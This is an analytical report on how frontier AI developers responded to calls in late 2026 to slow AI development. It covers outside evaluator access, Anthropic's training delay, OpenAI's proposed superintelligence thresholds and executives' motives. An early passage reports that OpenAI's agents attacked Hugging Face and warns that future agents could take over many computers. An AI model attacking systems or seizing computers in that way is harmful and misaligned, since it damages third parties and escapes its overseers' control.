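The two companies' positions had been converging for months when Amodei published his essay on 12 September 2026. In early June Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or pause AI, while OpenAI argued that the pace should not be up to "any one lab, company, or special interest group", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). By late July Altman had told reporters that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. On 6 September, two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution" and said he expected developers to slow down voluntarily, as Insurance Journal's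 *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026) reported. Coxon therefore cannot have started the executives' shift, though he may have sped it up.

Amodei said he wrote because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He estimated that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over large numbers of computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought even an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan.

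1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need the government's help, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

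Anthropic committed only to the first step. Outside evaluators can find that a company is moving too fast, but they do not slow it down.

Altman agreed the same day and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators on the same terms. Two days later, according to Reporter.gr's *AI-Υπέρ της επιβράδυνσης και ο Άλτμαν*, he welcomed federal safety requirements and said competition between American companies could not justify recklessness, but added that pacing did not mean stopping. Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

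ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg implied on 15 September that the industry did not need a general slowdown, and said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. Demis Hassabis had called that summer for an international standards body, but Google is not known to have matched the promise on evaluators. All five companies later signed the White House accord, which calls for outside auditors but not for the kind of access promised to evaluators.

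### What had changed by December

Anthropic came closest to keeping its promise. By mid-October, six employees of METR, the non-profit that tests AI systems, had desks, company computers and access to internal systems similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legal advice and the design of the models remained off limits. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to redactions. Reuters had earlier reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish.

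Anthropic's other choices of evaluator were weaker. SecureBio, which checks Anthropic's work on biological weapons, needs permission to publish. Accenture, the first evaluator Anthropic named, already ran a joint business with the company, although a group of evaluators had argued that nobody with other significant commercial ties to a developer should assess that developer, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

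On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but judged that the access fell well short of Altman's promise. The projects are short, the evaluators cannot access the company's internal messaging system, and none is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also said the company had retreated from the pledge. The published terms support their claim, although the researchers may resent their former employer.

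METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The finding is awkward because Amodei had said in September that the pace must fall.

On 30 November Anthropic's CEO announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and would wait longer if its safeguards were not good enough by then. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and similar work and was moving more than 100 others. It also planned to try out a rule against using a new frontier model to improve its successors for the first 14 days.

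Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial", because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up nearly half of it. Anthropic probably lost less than that, since smaller research projects continued during the delay. Still, it had now done something that Infobae had noted was missing from the September essay.

A few hours later Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before its models passed each threshold. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports their argument that common standards would let companies be cautious without falling behind. This is the same reasoning as in the two-company example, which holds only if the rule is binding.

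OpenAI did not explain who would enforce the limits. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), it proposed setting the thresholds mainly by how well a model predicts text, a measure that outsiders cannot verify and that misses some improvements in reasoning. A company could therefore cheat and still claim to comply. Amodei's proposal addresses that problem by giving a public agency the power to block training, so the result depends on how good the agency is.

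No frontier developers are known to have agreed on a joint limit by early December. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker, so at least one large competitor was not slowing its releases while Anthropic waited.

### Share sales and motive

Anthropic had already filed draft papers for its share offering when Amodei published the September essay, so he had a reason to impress investors with the power of AI. His November essay also pushed down shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday, according to Mynavi News. In it, he mentioned that Anthropic was replacing outside software with programs it built faster using Claude.

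But the essays also asked for an agency that could block Anthropic's products, and the company announced a delay to its next model only 11 days after listing. These would have been strange risks for an executive who cared only about the share price. The market's reaction was also unpredictable. AI shares fell on the first trading day after the September essay, when Trump had also just rejected a slowdown, but Anthropic's shares rose on the day of the November essay.

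American law also gives companies a motive to warn of risks. A company that sells shares to the public can be liable if it leaves out an important risk, so a warning in its prospectus may reflect little more than legal advice. Amodei's essays went much further than the law required, so they are better evidence of what he believes.

Altman endorsed pacing that September even though he had just ruled out a listing for 2026. This counts slightly against the idea that the executives were only promoting a share sale, although OpenAI still needed private investors.

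### When executives endorse their employees' warnings

According to Axios, Altman said the day after *Pacing the Frontier* appeared that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, although the letter looked like a message from employees to the government. An OpenAI researcher who signed it was then close to repeating company policy, so the 350 OpenAI names are weaker evidence of danger than they would have been if the company had objected.

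Employees' warnings probably carry more political weight when their chief executive endorses them. When employees say a safety rule is workable and their company's lobbyists say it is not, a hesitant legislator has an excuse to wait. She loses that excuse if the chief executive agrees with the employees, though she should check whether the lobbyists have changed their position too.

Employees can also hold the company to a public promise. Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, recalled watching outside auditors bargain with the company over small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why anyone was still negotiating when Altman had already promised evaluators employee-level access, and nobody had a good answer.
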